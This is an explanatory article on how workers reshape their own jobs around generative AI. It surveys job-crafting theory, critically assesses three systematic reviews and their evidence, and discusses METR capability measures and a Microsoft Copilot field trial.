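# Generative AI and job crafting: what systematic reviews find about how workers reshape their own jobs

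## What is job crafting?

Job crafting means changing one's own job. Employees craft their jobs when they take on an extra task, spend more time with one colleague and less with another, or come to see their work as serving a different purpose, even if the job description stays the same. Researchers in management and psychology have studied job crafting since 2001, in occupations from hospital cleaning to engineering. Interest grew again after late 2022, when ChatGPT and similar products brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) into ordinary office work and people began to rearrange their jobs around it. Systematic reviews, which search for earlier studies and select them by stated rules, have begun to collect the evidence on these changes. The reviews take their categories from the older research, where some of the main terms have more than one meaning.

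### Tasks, relationships and meaning

The management scholars Wrzesniewski and Dutton (2001), in *Crafting a Job*, introduced the term for changes that people make, in practice or in their own minds, to the boundaries of their tasks and working relationships. They distinguished three forms:

- **Task crafting** means changing the number, scope or kind of tasks one does, or how one does them. Some design engineers, for example, took on the unassigned work of connecting people and raising problems so that a project would get finished.
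- **Relational crafting** means changing with whom one interacts at work, how often and how. Hairdressers in one study told clients about themselves, asked personal questions in return, and sometimes "fired" clients they found unpleasant.
- **Cognitive crafting** means changing how one sees the job and its worth. Restaurant cooks did this when they thought of a meal as a single creation and stopped thinking of it as a string of preparation steps.

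Their best-known example combines all three. Dutton, Wrzesniewski and a colleague had interviewed 28 cleaners who held the same prescribed job at the same hospital. Some did only the necessary tasks and dealt with as few people as possible. They disliked cleaning and thought it took little skill. Others added tasks, timed their rounds to suit the ward, talked to patients and showed visitors around, and they saw themselves as helping sick people recover. Wrzesniewski and Dutton count both groups as crafters because both had changed the job. From the start, they also counted overworked employees who cut back to avoid exhaustion.

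Wrzesniewski and Dutton argue that people craft their jobs because they want control over their work, a good image of themselves and connection with others. In their theory, whether people act on these wishes depends on the opportunities they see. They have less room to change their tasks when those tasks interlock closely with colleagues' tasks or when a manager watches them closely. The article is theoretical, and its illustrative cases come mostly from other people's fieldwork. Later tests have not confirmed all of the theory, and some studies found no significant link between interlocking tasks and crafting.

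### How crafting differs from redesign and from private deals

Before 2001, job design researchers mostly treated managers as the people who shaped jobs, and measured how employees responded to the variety, autonomy and feedback in those jobs. Wrzesniewski and Dutton started instead with employees' own motives, and argued that these motives lead employees to change their jobs. An employee who quietly starts using a chatbot for her own minutes is crafting her job. It would be job redesign if her company bought a transcription service and took minute-writing out of everyone's duties.

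Crafting also differs from what organisational psychologists call an idiosyncratic deal, or i-deal, in which an employee negotiates a personal arrangement with the employer, such as flexible hours or extra training. Tims and Bakker (2010), in *Job crafting*, point out that crafters don't negotiate their changes, that managers may never notice them, and that the changes need not suit the organisation's goals. They cite an interview study in which 78% of 105 people reported at least one attempt at crafting, usually without a supervisor's knowledge. According to Zhang and Parker (2018), in *Reorienting job crafting research*, a review of 125 articles, crafting needs no formal approval but stays within what bosses and peers will accept.

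Researchers disagree about what counts as job crafting. Zhang and Parker start from a definition by the management researchers Bruning and Campion, who require a lasting or semi-lasting change to a job that already has a clear description. That excludes self-employed consultants, who have no prescribed job to depart from. Tims and Bakker, by contrast, allow for crafting that lasts only as long as a busy period. The disagreement matters for generative AI because much of what workers do with it is short-lived experimentation. Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, a review of 23 studies of people using these tools in their occupations, also include a study of freelancers, many of whom could not craft their jobs under the stricter definition.

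### A second tradition: demands and resources

Tims and Bakker criticized early research for using measures that often failed to capture change. Asking people how often they talk to colleagues, for example, does not show whether they have changed how often they do so. Tims and Bakker took more exact terms from the job demands–resources model, an established theory of stress and motivation at work.

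In that model, job demands are the aspects of a job that require sustained effort and therefore tire the worker, such as time pressure or emotionally difficult clients. Job resources are the aspects that help the worker reach goals, cope with demands, or learn and grow, such as autonomy, feedback and a supportive supervisor. Heavy demands over a long time exhaust people, while resources motivate them. Researchers also divide demands into challenging ones, which can help a person learn or achieve something, and hindering ones, which only get in the way.

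Tims, Bakker and Derks-Theunissen (2012), in *Development and validation of the job crafting scale*, accordingly defined crafting as the changes that employees initiate in their own demands and resources in order to reach personal goals. From three studies in the Netherlands, with 1,181 participants in total, they built a questionnaire of 21 items that covers four kinds of behaviour:

- increasing structural resources, for instance opportunities to develop
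- increasing social resources, for instance by asking a supervisor for feedback
- increasing challenging demands, for instance by taking on extra tasks
- decreasing hindering demands, for instance by making the job less emotionally intense

People's answers about their own crafting partly matched their peers' reports, and also correlated with colleagues' ratings of their engagement and performance. This is somewhat reassuring about self-reports, but the correlation with performance doesn't show whether crafting makes people perform better or good performers craft more.

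The two traditions overlap a great deal but differ on the purpose of crafting. In Wrzesniewski and Dutton's theory, people craft their jobs to find meaning and a sense of who they are at work, while in the demands–resources tradition they do it to fit the job to their abilities and needs. The traditions also disagree about cognitive crafting. Tims, Bakker and their colleagues regarded rethinking one's job as passive adaptation because it leaves the content of the job unchanged. Zhang and Parker side with the original theory and count a deliberate change in how people see their job as crafting. However, 68 of the 90 empirical studies published between 2012 and their 2018 search came from the demands–resources tradition, and Zhang and Parker found little evidence on cognitive crafting. The statistics on job crafting are therefore much more about what people do than about how they see their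 work.

### Approach and avoidance

Zhang and Parker tried to bring the traditions together by first dividing job crafting into two kinds. **Approach crafting** is a deliberate effort to gain something positive from work, such as challenge, skill or more interesting tasks, while **avoidance crafting** is a deliberate effort to escape something negative, such as overload or a hostile project. They then divided each kind by whether workers change their behaviour or their thinking, and by whether the change concerns resources or demands, which gave eight types.

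Zhang and Parker put approach and avoidance at the top because the two are almost uncorrelated. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), the correlations between approach behaviours and avoidance behaviours were between 0.005 and 0.133, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations among approach behaviours were between 0.398 and 0.671. Whether someone seeks out challenges therefore barely predicts whether they also shed burdens. Zhang and Parker found several studies that add the two into a single score, and they strongly advise against doing so.

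Regulatory focus theory makes a closely related distinction between a concern with growth and gains (promotion) and a concern with safety and losses (prevention). In *Job crafting revisited*, Bindl, Unsworth and colleagues (2019) applied this distinction to task, relationship, skill and cognitive crafting, each of which can take either form. Across three studies, they found that the two forms relate differently to innovative performance. In *Technology Implementation and Job Crafting*, a review of workplace technology, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) link promotion-focused crafting to workers who see a technology as a challenge and prevention-focused crafting to workers who see it as a hindrance.

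Many authors treat the two pairs as near-synonyms, which does little harm for most purposes, but a preventive motive can lead to approach crafting. For example, someone who fears for her job may respond by learning a new tool, and seeking out a skill is approach crafting. Zhang and Parker cite meta-analyses in which prevention-minded people did slightly more approach crafting. They had not expected this result, and it is one of their reasons for preferring the broader pair.

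### An invented example: a designer's week

Suppose that in one week a designer at a small agency hands her meeting notes to a chatbot, uses it to attempt a harder brief than she would normally accept, and stops asking a colleague for feedback on her drafts. By Friday she has also started to see herself as an editor, who selects and corrects, rather than as someone who draws. The concepts apply to her week as follows.

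| Act | Form of crafting | Demands and resources | Approach or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands meeting notes to a chatbot | Task | Reduces a demand | Depends on the definition |
| Attempts a harder brief | Task | Increases a challenging demand | Approach |
| Stops asking a colleague for feedback | Relational | Gives up a social resource | Avoidance if she is escaping criticism |
| Sees herself as an editor | Cognitive | Not covered by the 21-item scale | Approach if she finds new worth in the role; avoidance if she is playing down a loss |

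The designer's lost feedback is more difficult to classify than her harder brief, because the questionnaire by Tims and colleagues has a dimension for increasing social resources but none for reducing them. She would score low on seeking feedback, as would someone who had never sought any. Her motive is also unclear. She may dread her colleague's comments, or she may think the chatbot gives her the same comments faster, in which case the act looks more like approach.

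Her new view of herself resembles what Law and Varanasi call role re-framing, in which people start to base their self-worth on their original ideas instead of their technical skill. This could be growth or consolation, depending on how she feels about no longer doing the drawing.

The meeting notes are the hardest of the four acts to classify. Law and Varanasi class delegating such work as avoidance crafting. Their examples include people who had generative AI condense material into meeting notes, and one person who was glad to outsource work they did not enjoy to ChatGPT. They take their terms from Zhang and Parker but apply avoidance broadly, to practices that reduce negative outcomes of work. On that reading, delegating the notes is avoidance crafting because it spares the designer tedium.

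In their own scheme, however, Zhang and Parker count improving a work process to deal with workload as approach crafting, because the worker tackles the burden rather than stepping away from it. They also include "optimizing demands", a later addition to the literature that means making work processes more efficient. A designer who sets up a chatbot to produce usable notes in two minutes fits that description well.

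According to Zhang and Parker, however, most questionnaires on avoidance crafting ask about fairly simple withdrawal. *Exploring job crafting* (2019), written for managers, uses the term in the same way, contrasting "goal-oriented" approach crafting with "withdrawal-oriented" avoidance crafting. Other questionnaires do not clearly separate approach from avoidance. The one that Sun and colleagues found most often in studies of technology includes an item about changing the scope or types of one's tasks. Someone who had taken on work could agree with it as readily as someone who had dropped some.

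The label therefore determines which evidence seems to apply to the designer. In the surveys that Zhang and Parker reviewed, people who reported more avoidance crafting tended to be less engaged, less satisfied and under more strain. One study that followed workers over time found that avoidance and exhaustion reinforced each other, and in another, the colleagues of avoiders reported more conflict and heavier workloads. If handing over the notes is avoidance, these findings suggest it may be harmful for her. But optimizing demands went with higher engagement, and a further study found that people who scored high on every kind of crafting, including avoidance, were more engaged than people who scored low on all of them. Shedding a task may therefore do little harm when it is part of a wider effort to improve the job, and findings about withdrawal are a poor guide to how automating the notes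 will affect the designer.

Even a correct label does not establish whether a change is good. If the designer spends the saved hour on the harder brief, she has probably gained. But if writing notes helped her notice a client's doubts, she may now miss them, and a colleague who relies on a faulty summary is worse off. Approach crafting also has risks. The harder brief could overload her, and pasting confidential material into the chatbot could cause her agency legal trouble. Wrzesniewski and Dutton argued in 2001 that crafting serves the employee and is neither good nor bad in itself for the organisation. An assembly-line worker who rearranges his tasks might raise output or disrupt the whole line. Judging a particular change requires knowing what the worker wanted from it, what she did with the time or energy it freed, and who else it affected.

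Generative AI is an unusually convenient tool for job crafting. Tools such as ChatGPT are often free or cheap, as Sun and colleagues note, so employees can adopt them quickly without waiting for their employer to choose a system. Law and Varanasi add that the tools are versatile and easy to configure, so a worker can use one product for many tasks and also adjust the product itself, a practice they call technology crafting.

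## Which reviews exist, and what evidence do they rest on?

Three systematic reviews deal directly with job crafting and AI or other workplace technology. Law and Varanasi studied how people change their own work when they start using generative AI. Sun and colleagues studied how any workplace technology, from smartphones to robots, relates to job crafting. Qiao (2026), in *AI-induced job crafting*, studied how employees' views of AI relate to their crafting, in particular whether it matters if they see AI as an opportunity or a threat.

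| | Law and Varanasi | Sun and colleagues | Qiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | ACM Digital Library | Scopus | Web of Science, Scopus, PubMed, PsycINFO |
| Publication dates | 2022 to July 2024 | 2001 to 1 April 2024 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Records found | 665 | 37,442 | 316 |
| Studies included | 23 | 40 | 15 |
| Studies of generative AI | All 23 | Probably none | 1 that names it |
| Methods of the studies | Mostly qualitative | 28 of 40 quantitative | 12 of 15 quantitative |
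| Most useful for | Kinds of change | Conditions that go with crafting | Views of AI that go with crafting |

### What each search could find

Law and Varanasi explored four digital libraries and asked 15 researchers for recommendations, then chose the library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which holds much of the research on how people use computers. They searched titles and abstracts for names of generative AI tools, such as "ChatGPT" and "Midjourney", combined with words for work, such as "practitioner" and "employee". They narrowed 665 papers to 27 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 23 by reading the full texts. They wanted a varied set of studies to interpret and did not try to find every relevant one.

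Law and Varanasi did not include "job crafting" in their search terms, and none of the reviewed studies they cite has it in the title. They applied the concept afterwards, so they usually decided themselves which changes counted as crafting. Some cases fit the concept poorly. In one study, a chatbot took over routine calls that health care telephone operators had made to older adults. Law and Varanasi discuss this under relational crafting, but the study describes a public health programme and the operators probably did not choose the chatbot, so the change was probably job redesign rather than crafting.

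Law and Varanasi's selection rules also limit what their review can show. A paper had to treat changed work practices as a key theme, so a study in which office workers tried ChatGPT and carried on as before would not have qualified. They also excluded experiments that compared people working with and without AI, evaluations of new systems, and papers that focused on quantitative methods. The review is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of change occur and of how workers explain them, but it cannot show how common the changes are or whether they make people more productive. Its statement that "many" practitioners delegate routine tasks refers to the papers reviewed, and Law and Varanasi do not report how many papers support each theme.

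Sun and colleagues searched much more broadly. They paired 19 terms for technology with 10 terms for crafting, some as broad as "computer" and "proactive behavior", and ran 190 searches. After removing duplicates, they had 20,433 records. They removed everything except peer-reviewed journal articles, filtered the rest by keyword with reference-management software, then checked the remaining 698 by hand and kept 40. They excluded studies of changes imposed by managers and studies that merely took place in a high-tech company.

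Sun and colleagues excluded conference papers, which ruled out a great deal of evidence on generative AI. Researchers in human–computer interaction publish much of their work in conference proceedings, and most of the studies in Law and Varanasi's review appeared there.

Qiao's search combined terms for AI and crafting with terms for psychological processes, such as "threat appraisal" and "job insecurity". After removing 57 duplicates, Qiao screened 259 records, read 36 articles in full and kept 15. Qiao excluded studies that tested only a direct link between AI and crafting, which matters when judging the review's conclusion that employees' appraisals of AI matter more than AI itself.

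### Who and which tools the studies cover

The 23 studies in Law and Varanasi's review cover 18 occupations in 11 industries, but 15 of the studies are about technology or design roles. The remaining eight cover all the other occupations, including artists, writers and speech-language pathologists. Several studies include software developers, but all the examples from fact-checking come from a single study of one group of interviewees, and all those from speech-language pathology also come from a single study. The tools were mostly off-the-shelf products of the time, such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and Copilot, along with AI features in design and note-taking software.

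Sun and colleagues cover a different group of workers. Hospitality was the most common setting, with 10 articles, followed by manufacturing and retail with seven each. Only four articles included workers at technology firms. Employees in hotels, factories and shops may have less freedom to choose their tools than designers or developers do. Of the 38 empirical studies, 17 used data from China, and no other country contributed more than three.

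AI was the most frequently studied technology in the review, with 14 articles, but the review's table of technologies does not separate generative AI from other kinds. None of the reviewed AI studies in its reference list mentions a generative tool in its title. The titles refer to organisations' adoption of AI in general, AI-enabled personnel analytics, and smartphone assistants such as Siri. Five of the 14 articles appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Probably none or almost none of the 14 are therefore about generative tools. Some employees who answered a survey about "AI" in 2023 may have had ChatGPT in mind, but the results cannot show how many.

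Sun and colleagues nevertheless make several statements about generative AI, based largely on one qualitative study of entry-level professionals by Mayer, Baygi and Buwalda (2025). The study appeared after the search had ended. According to a footnote, it was not among the 40 reviewed articles and played no part in developing the themes. However, Sun and colleagues list "signal crafting" (efforts to shape how others see one's role and professional identity) among the themes drawn from the 40 articles, and their passage on it cites only Mayer and her co-authors.

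Qiao chose 2022 as the starting year because ChatGPT was released then, but only one of the 15 studies, a survey by Yan and colleagues (2025), is explicitly about generative AI. Others measured employees' views of AI in general, or of "smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms" taken together. One looked at radiologists, whose AI tools typically analyse scans. Most of the studies come from Asia, particularly China and Indonesia, and Qiao warns that employees in more individualistic cultures may respond differently.

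### How the reviewers drew their findings

Law and Varanasi used thematic synthesis, a method for combining qualitative studies whose results are descriptions and quotations. It works in three steps:

1. The reviewers collect and select the studies.
2. They read the findings of each study line by line and attach short labels, called codes, to the ideas they meet. Law and Varanasi ended up with 31 codes.
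3. They group the codes into broader themes that go beyond what any single study reported. Law and Varanasi arrived at 13 themes, using job crafting theory as a guide.

One theme, "AI managerial labor", groups together a developer who reads and validates everything the AI produces, a designer who repairs generated images in Photoshop, and fact-checkers who host a model themselves to protect sensitive material. The original studies may not have used this term or described the three activities as the same kind of work. The theme is useful because it highlights a pattern across occupations, but other reviewers might have grouped the activities differently.

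Sun and colleagues also grouped their material into themes and arranged the themes in a sequence. In their model, a new technology changes the demands and resources that employees perceive, employees judge it a challenge or a hindrance, and that judgement affects how they craft their jobs and how they fare afterwards. The steps come from four theories. The best known, the job demands–resources model, appears in 12 of the articles, and the other three appear in four articles each. Sun and colleagues present their model as a way to connect explanations of single stages, so evidence for the separate links is not a test of the whole sequence.

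The survey results are hard to combine because the studies measured crafting in different ways. In Sun and colleagues' set, 31 articles used 19 instruments to measure crafting or related behaviour. Qiao faced the same problem on a smaller scale and summarised the studies in words instead of calculating an average effect.

Qiao also counted behaviour that is only close to job crafting. Li, Choi and Kim (2025) surveyed withdrawal from work, using a 12-item instrument from a 1992 article about employees' substance use, and Qiao counted this as avoidance crafting. Qin, Wang and Jiang (2025) presented people with scenarios and measured whether they would learn more or withhold knowledge. People can withhold knowledge or mentally withdraw from work without changing their jobs, so part of the evidence on avoidance crafting is about disengagement. Qiao found the same general pattern in studies that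 measured crafting explicitly and in the others, but the groups were very small and the comparison was made only in words.

### How good the evidence is

Only Qiao reports a quality rating for individual studies. Using the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, a checklist that covers sampling, measurement and analysis, Qiao rated the risk of bias as unclear in 11 of the 12 quantitative studies and high in the other. For all 12, Qiao could not tell whether the researchers had dealt adequately with confounding, meaning other factors that might explain an association. For example, employees with more autonomy might both like AI better and find it easier to change their jobs.

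Qiao nonetheless describes the overall quality as "moderate to good", reasoning that most of the doubts come from incomplete reporting. That is generous, because researchers may not have used the safeguards they did not report. Some designs were stronger than a single questionnaire. At least four of the surveys collected data in two or three waves, and Cheng, Lin and Kong (2023) asked supervisors to rate their employees' crafting. These designs reduce the risk that a person's mood on one day affects all the answers, but they cannot establish that workers' views of AI caused their crafting.

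The selection of studies raises further doubts. Qiao, the sole author, did most of the screening. A second reviewer independently judged 60 of the 259 titles and abstracts, a sample that Qiao says was random. The two agreed on 54 of the 60 (90%), including 19 and excluding 35, and each included three that the other rejected.

Reviewers usually report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each reviewer here included 22 records and excluded 38, which gives an expected chance agreement of

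(22/60)² + (38/60)² ≈ 0.54,

and therefore

kappa = (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.78.

Qiao reports 0.71, but the correct figure is better, so the mistake does little harm in itself. It is more troubling that each reviewer kept 22 of the 60 sampled records (37%), while Qiao kept only 36 of all 259 (14%). A random sample of 60 should contain about eight of those 36 records, and 22 is far too many to be chance. Perhaps the reviewers applied looser criteria in the check than Qiao did in the screening, or perhaps the sample was not random. Either way, the check is weak evidence that the final selection was reliable.

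Some of Qiao's citations also conflict with the review's own tables. For example, the text cites Cheng, Lin and Kong for the benefits of knowing about AI, but the table lists their topic as locus of control, a person's belief about how far they control what happens to them. It is therefore safer to check the original study before relying on a particular claim in this review.

Law and Varanasi screened papers independently, with the authors' names hidden, and discussed the uncertain ones. They excluded "low-quality studies" but do not explain how they judged quality. Besides interview studies, their set includes an autoethnography, in which a researcher examines their own experience, and Law and Varanasi describe some of its findings as things that practitioners do. Several other papers analyse developers' recorded conversations with ChatGPT or code changes that Copilot helped to describe.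 These records show what people typed, which interviews cannot, but reveal little about the rest of the developer's job.

Sun and colleagues used peer review to filter articles and describe no quality assessment of the 40 they included. They note that most of the research depends on employees' own reports, and that the studies rarely examine effects on teams or organisations.

### How much the reviews overlap

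The three reviews draw on about 75 different publications. The reviews by Qiao and by Sun and colleagues have at least two in common, the surveys by Cheng, Lin and Kong (2023) and by He, Teng and Song (2024). They probably share a third, an interview study by Perez, Conway and Roques (2022), because the journal that published it appears in Sun and colleagues' list of outlets. Both surveys concern challenge and hindrance appraisals, so when the two reviews agree about appraisals, they rely partly on the same evidence.

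The studies Law and Varanasi reviewed do not appear to overlap with those in the other two reviews. They cite Perez and colleagues only as background. Agreement between their review and the other two would therefore be more informative, but the reviews seldom address the same point. Theirs describes what designers and developers do with ChatGPT, while the other two mainly report correlations between hotel or factory employees' opinions of AI and their answers on a job crafting questionnaire.

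Several other recent reviews cover related topics. *From Tool to Social Actor* (2026), a preprint, reviews 84 studies of how conversational AI affects employees' experience of work. Dubey (2026), in *Generative AI in the Workplace*, reviews 40 empirical and conceptual studies on productivity, job insecurity and employees' expectations about employment. *Job Crafting Revisited: Current Insights, Emerging Challenges, and Future Directions* (2026) covers job crafting in general, including how employers can encourage it and when it may lead to overload. Other reviews look at professional identity and meaning. As of early December 2026, the most recent systematic review of generative AI and job crafting appears to be that of Sun and colleagues, published in August 2026. Their search ended more than two years before publication.

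### How far the tools have moved since

The delay matters because the tools have changed so much. One measure of that change is the time horizon, introduced by the nonprofit METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to an AI model. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

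According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and was about an hour in March 2025. If that trend held in the preceding months, the best models in July 2024, when Law and Varanasi's search ended, could complete tasks of roughly half an hour. Most people in the reviewed studies used older models, because interviews take place months before a paper appears.

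Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November), found that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown about sixteenfold between July 2024 and November 2026, from roughly half an hour to eight hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that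 going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since most of the growth after mid-2024 was above half an hour, it probably reflects a larger improvement than the same multiple would have earlier.

These figures apply best to software, and much less well to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing between two design concepts, or deciding what a client really wants, is more like these tests than like fixing a bug.

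Performance in real workplaces also lags behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For a success rate of 80%, the projected task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Even so, AI can do much more now than it could in 2024. A developer in one of the reviewed studies asked ChatGPT for a short script to rename files, but developers can now give an AI agent a task that would once have taken them a working day.

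The evidence on software developers, which makes up a large part of Law and Varanasi's review, has therefore probably aged fastest. Findings about how much of a task developers can delegate, and how often they have to correct the result, depend heavily on the model, though their reasons for delegating, such as boredom or a deadline, depend on it less. Some findings from the surveys in the other two reviews may stay accurate longer, because a link between feeling threatened by AI and crafting defensively could persist as the tools improve. But the number of people who feel threatened could have changed considerably since the surveys.

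## How do practitioners change their tasks?

The practitioners in the studies that Law and Varanasi reviewed mostly either handed work to a generative AI tool or kept the work and used the tool to do it better. Some also took on tasks they lacked the skill for. Law and Varanasi conclude that many people delegate routine work to concentrate on the core of their jobs. Researchers who measured behaviour have confirmed that some routine work shrinks, but they have learned much less about how people use the time they save.

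### Seven stages of work

Law and Varanasi found task crafting at seven stages of work, from learning about a problem to managing a whole project. The table sorts their cases by whether people mainly wanted to save effort or improve the result. Several come from user-experience (UX) practitioners, who study how people use a product and design it accordingly.

| Stage | Handing the work over | Doing the work better |
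|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A fact-checker has ChatGPT summarise the day's headlines | An interface designer presses a chatbot for more ideas |
| Analysis | A UX researcher has an AI feature summarise brainstorming notes | A product designer asks ChatGPT for five insights from 75 survey answers |
| Making artifacts | Developers ask for whole new features | No clear case |
| Quality assurance | Developers have ChatGPT restructure existing code | UX practitioners generate scenarios for user tests |
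| Delivery | Developers have a tool write the documentation for their code | UX designers generate mock-ups to make an idea clearer |
| Logistics | Fact-checkers have a tool transcribe and translate | No clear case |
| Overall management | No clear case | A speech-language pathologist sets up a reusable routine for intake forms |

The fact-checker's team no longer has to search for trending topics by hand, because the process is almost fully automated. Every six hours, the team feeds the past day's 200 top headlines into ChatGPT, which summarises the main narratives and picks out the names of people and places. The team gets the results by email. The interface designer still comes up with ideas herself, but uses the chatbot to widen the range by repeatedly asking it for more.

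Other cases are harder to classify. Law and Varanasi classify the product designer with the 75 survey answers as actively working with the tool to improve her analysis. But ChatGPT read the answers and drew the insights, much as the AI feature in the UX researcher's digital whiteboard did the summarising. Law and Varanasi also discuss the test scenarios and mock-ups mainly as ways of offloading work, although the designers also wanted better products and clearer communication. For many of these cases, it is more informative to ask which part of the task the worker kept than to choose a category.

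Practitioners kept the least work for themselves when they were making things. Some handed over only a small part. One creative practitioner said they could have produced certain images in Photoshop, but that the tool made them instantly and at least as well. Some developers asked for entire features. Law and Varanasi were surprised that practitioners delegated more than they collaborated at this stage. The finding is notable because designers and developers would normally regard making things as the centre of their jobs.

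Law and Varanasi say that a significant proportion of the practices belonged to discovery, though the table cannot show where most of the change happens. They also cite Takaffoli and colleagues, who found that UX practitioners used generative AI more for research than for design, and more on their own than as a team.

### How firm the cases are

Some of these practices were well established when researchers recorded them, while others were still plans. The fact-checking cases come from Wolfe and Mitra's *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024). Between October 2023 and January 2024, they held 30 interviews with 38 people, including investigators, managers and engineers, at 29 organisations in 19 countries. They found participants through an international network of fact-checkers, personal contacts and cold emails, and interviewed them only in English.

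Wolfe and Mitra sorted 31 uses of generative AI by the most advanced stage that any organisation had reached. Thirteen were in use, including transcription, translation and the search for leads. Seven were in development, and participants had only imagined the other 11. A use counted as "in use" even if only one organisation had adopted it.

Law and Varanasi set out to exclude speculative experiences, but they did not always distinguish these from actual use. For example, they write that fact-checkers in a Sudanese newsroom used AI to challenge the assumptions in their own articles. Wolfe and Mitra list that use as in development.

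For creative work, Law and Varanasi draw repeatedly on *Evolving Roles and Workflows of Creative Practitioners* (Palani and Ramos, 2024). The study combined interviews, videos and survey responses from people such as designers, developers and architects, who looked back on projects they had completed with generative AI. This method is good for learning how a tool fits into a whole project, but it leaves out people who gave up on a tool before finishing anything.

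In a study by Suh and colleagues, the speech-language pathologist described the routine in an online community post: collecting information through a form, removing personal details, and pasting the rest into ChatGPT with evaluation notes and a standard prompt. The form was still unfinished at the time. The case shows what the pathologist hoped to do, and perhaps what colleagues copied, but not that the routine saved anyone time.

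### Tasks beyond one's own skill

Generative AI also lets people do tasks they never learned. At one start-up without a dedicated writer, designers asked ChatGPT whether the wording in their product was appropriate. Fact-checkers turned articles into audio for platforms such as TikTok. Lecturers used AI to proofread manuscripts in a language that was not their own.

In each case, the worker describes the desired result, the tool supplies the missing skill, and the worker decides whether to accept the output. The worker can repeat the task as long as the tool is available, but may be no better at it than before. Law and Varanasi distinguish this from using AI to learn, as when developers ask it to explain a programming library. Both uses are task crafting because they widen the range of tasks a person can take on.

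Deciding whether to accept the result is the hardest part for someone who lacks the skill. A lecturer who needs help with English may not notice that a corrected sentence has changed its meaning. Law and Varanasi write that practitioners completed such tasks successfully, but they rely mostly on practitioners' own accounts of their work. Their example of fact-checkers using AI to connect instantly with a larger audience is also doubtful, because it sounds like the automated tip lines that Wolfe and Mitra list as still in development.

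Newer data show that many people do attempt work outside their own occupation. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article about research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, reports that 76% of the people using a coding agent were software engineers, so about a quarter had other jobs. The figure doesn't measure the quality of their code.

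### Routine work or core work?

Law and Varanasi describe the overall direction of change in three ways. In the abstract, they write that many professionals delegate routine tasks to focus on core responsibilities. In the discussion, they add that some also hand over abstract and creative tasks, then regularly fix the tool's mistakes. In the conclusion, they write that AI use is shifting demand "from high-level abstract thinking to more routine tasks".

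The first two statements are compatible, and the cases support both. Fact-checkers delegated transcription to generative AI and developers delegated repetitive code, but developers also delegated whole features and designers delegated the production of finished images. The abstract does not cover these last two uses.

The conclusion has much weaker support. Law and Varanasi report no comparison of how much abstract and routine work people did before and after they adopted AI, which would be needed to establish a shift in demand. The closest case is a graphic artist who began giving his ideas to Midjourney to illustrate and then correcting its errors. He did much less of the drawing but still supplied the ideas. Law and Varanasi also describe workers re-framing their roles around original ideas rather than technical skill, which suggests a shift towards abstract work. They say that checking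 AI output still requires human intuition, so it is odd to count it as routine.

Some of the confusion arises because "routine" and "peripheral" mean different things. A task is routine if it takes little judgement or imagination, and peripheral if it matters little to the job. Law and Varanasi describe the lecturers' proofreading as routine but core. Transcription is peripheral for a fact-checker, but it is the whole job for a transcriber. A worker who delegates only routine tasks can therefore still give up a core part of the job.

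*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that tasks workers describe as creative and enjoyable are more likely to be highly exposed to AI, as are tasks that give them a sense of freedom. Exposure means that AI could affect a task, and workers may still choose to keep it. Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) interviewed 25 professional writers, including some who resisted generative AI, and found that resistance was itself a way of crafting the job.

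Very few of the reviewed cases support the claim that delegation frees time for core work. The practitioner who no longer had to make images in Photoshop said this left time "to dabble in other areas", which may or may not have been core work. Some UX practitioners and office workers had AI condense their material while they concentrated on explaining important business decisions. These are people's own impressions of how they used their time, and nobody checked them against records.

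### Where the saved time goes

The best available test is a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024 (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, and could use it however they liked for six months. The software logged how long people spent in each application.

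People with access to Copilot used it in 41% of the weeks on average, and many seldom used it. Dillon and colleagues therefore estimated both the effect of receiving access and the larger effect on people who became regular users because of it, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Receiving access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. The table shows the estimates for regular users.

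| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | 0.8 hours less |
| Longer blocks without email | 26.2 hours | 4.0 hours more |
| Time in online meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change |
| Time writing in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change |

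Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, in 31% less time. Since email is overhead for most workers, this is good evidence that AI can shrink peripheral work. But users did not clearly complete more documents, and Dillon and colleagues saw no sign that they took on new responsibilities. They suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. Workers can handle their own email differently, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings or divide up writing in a new way.

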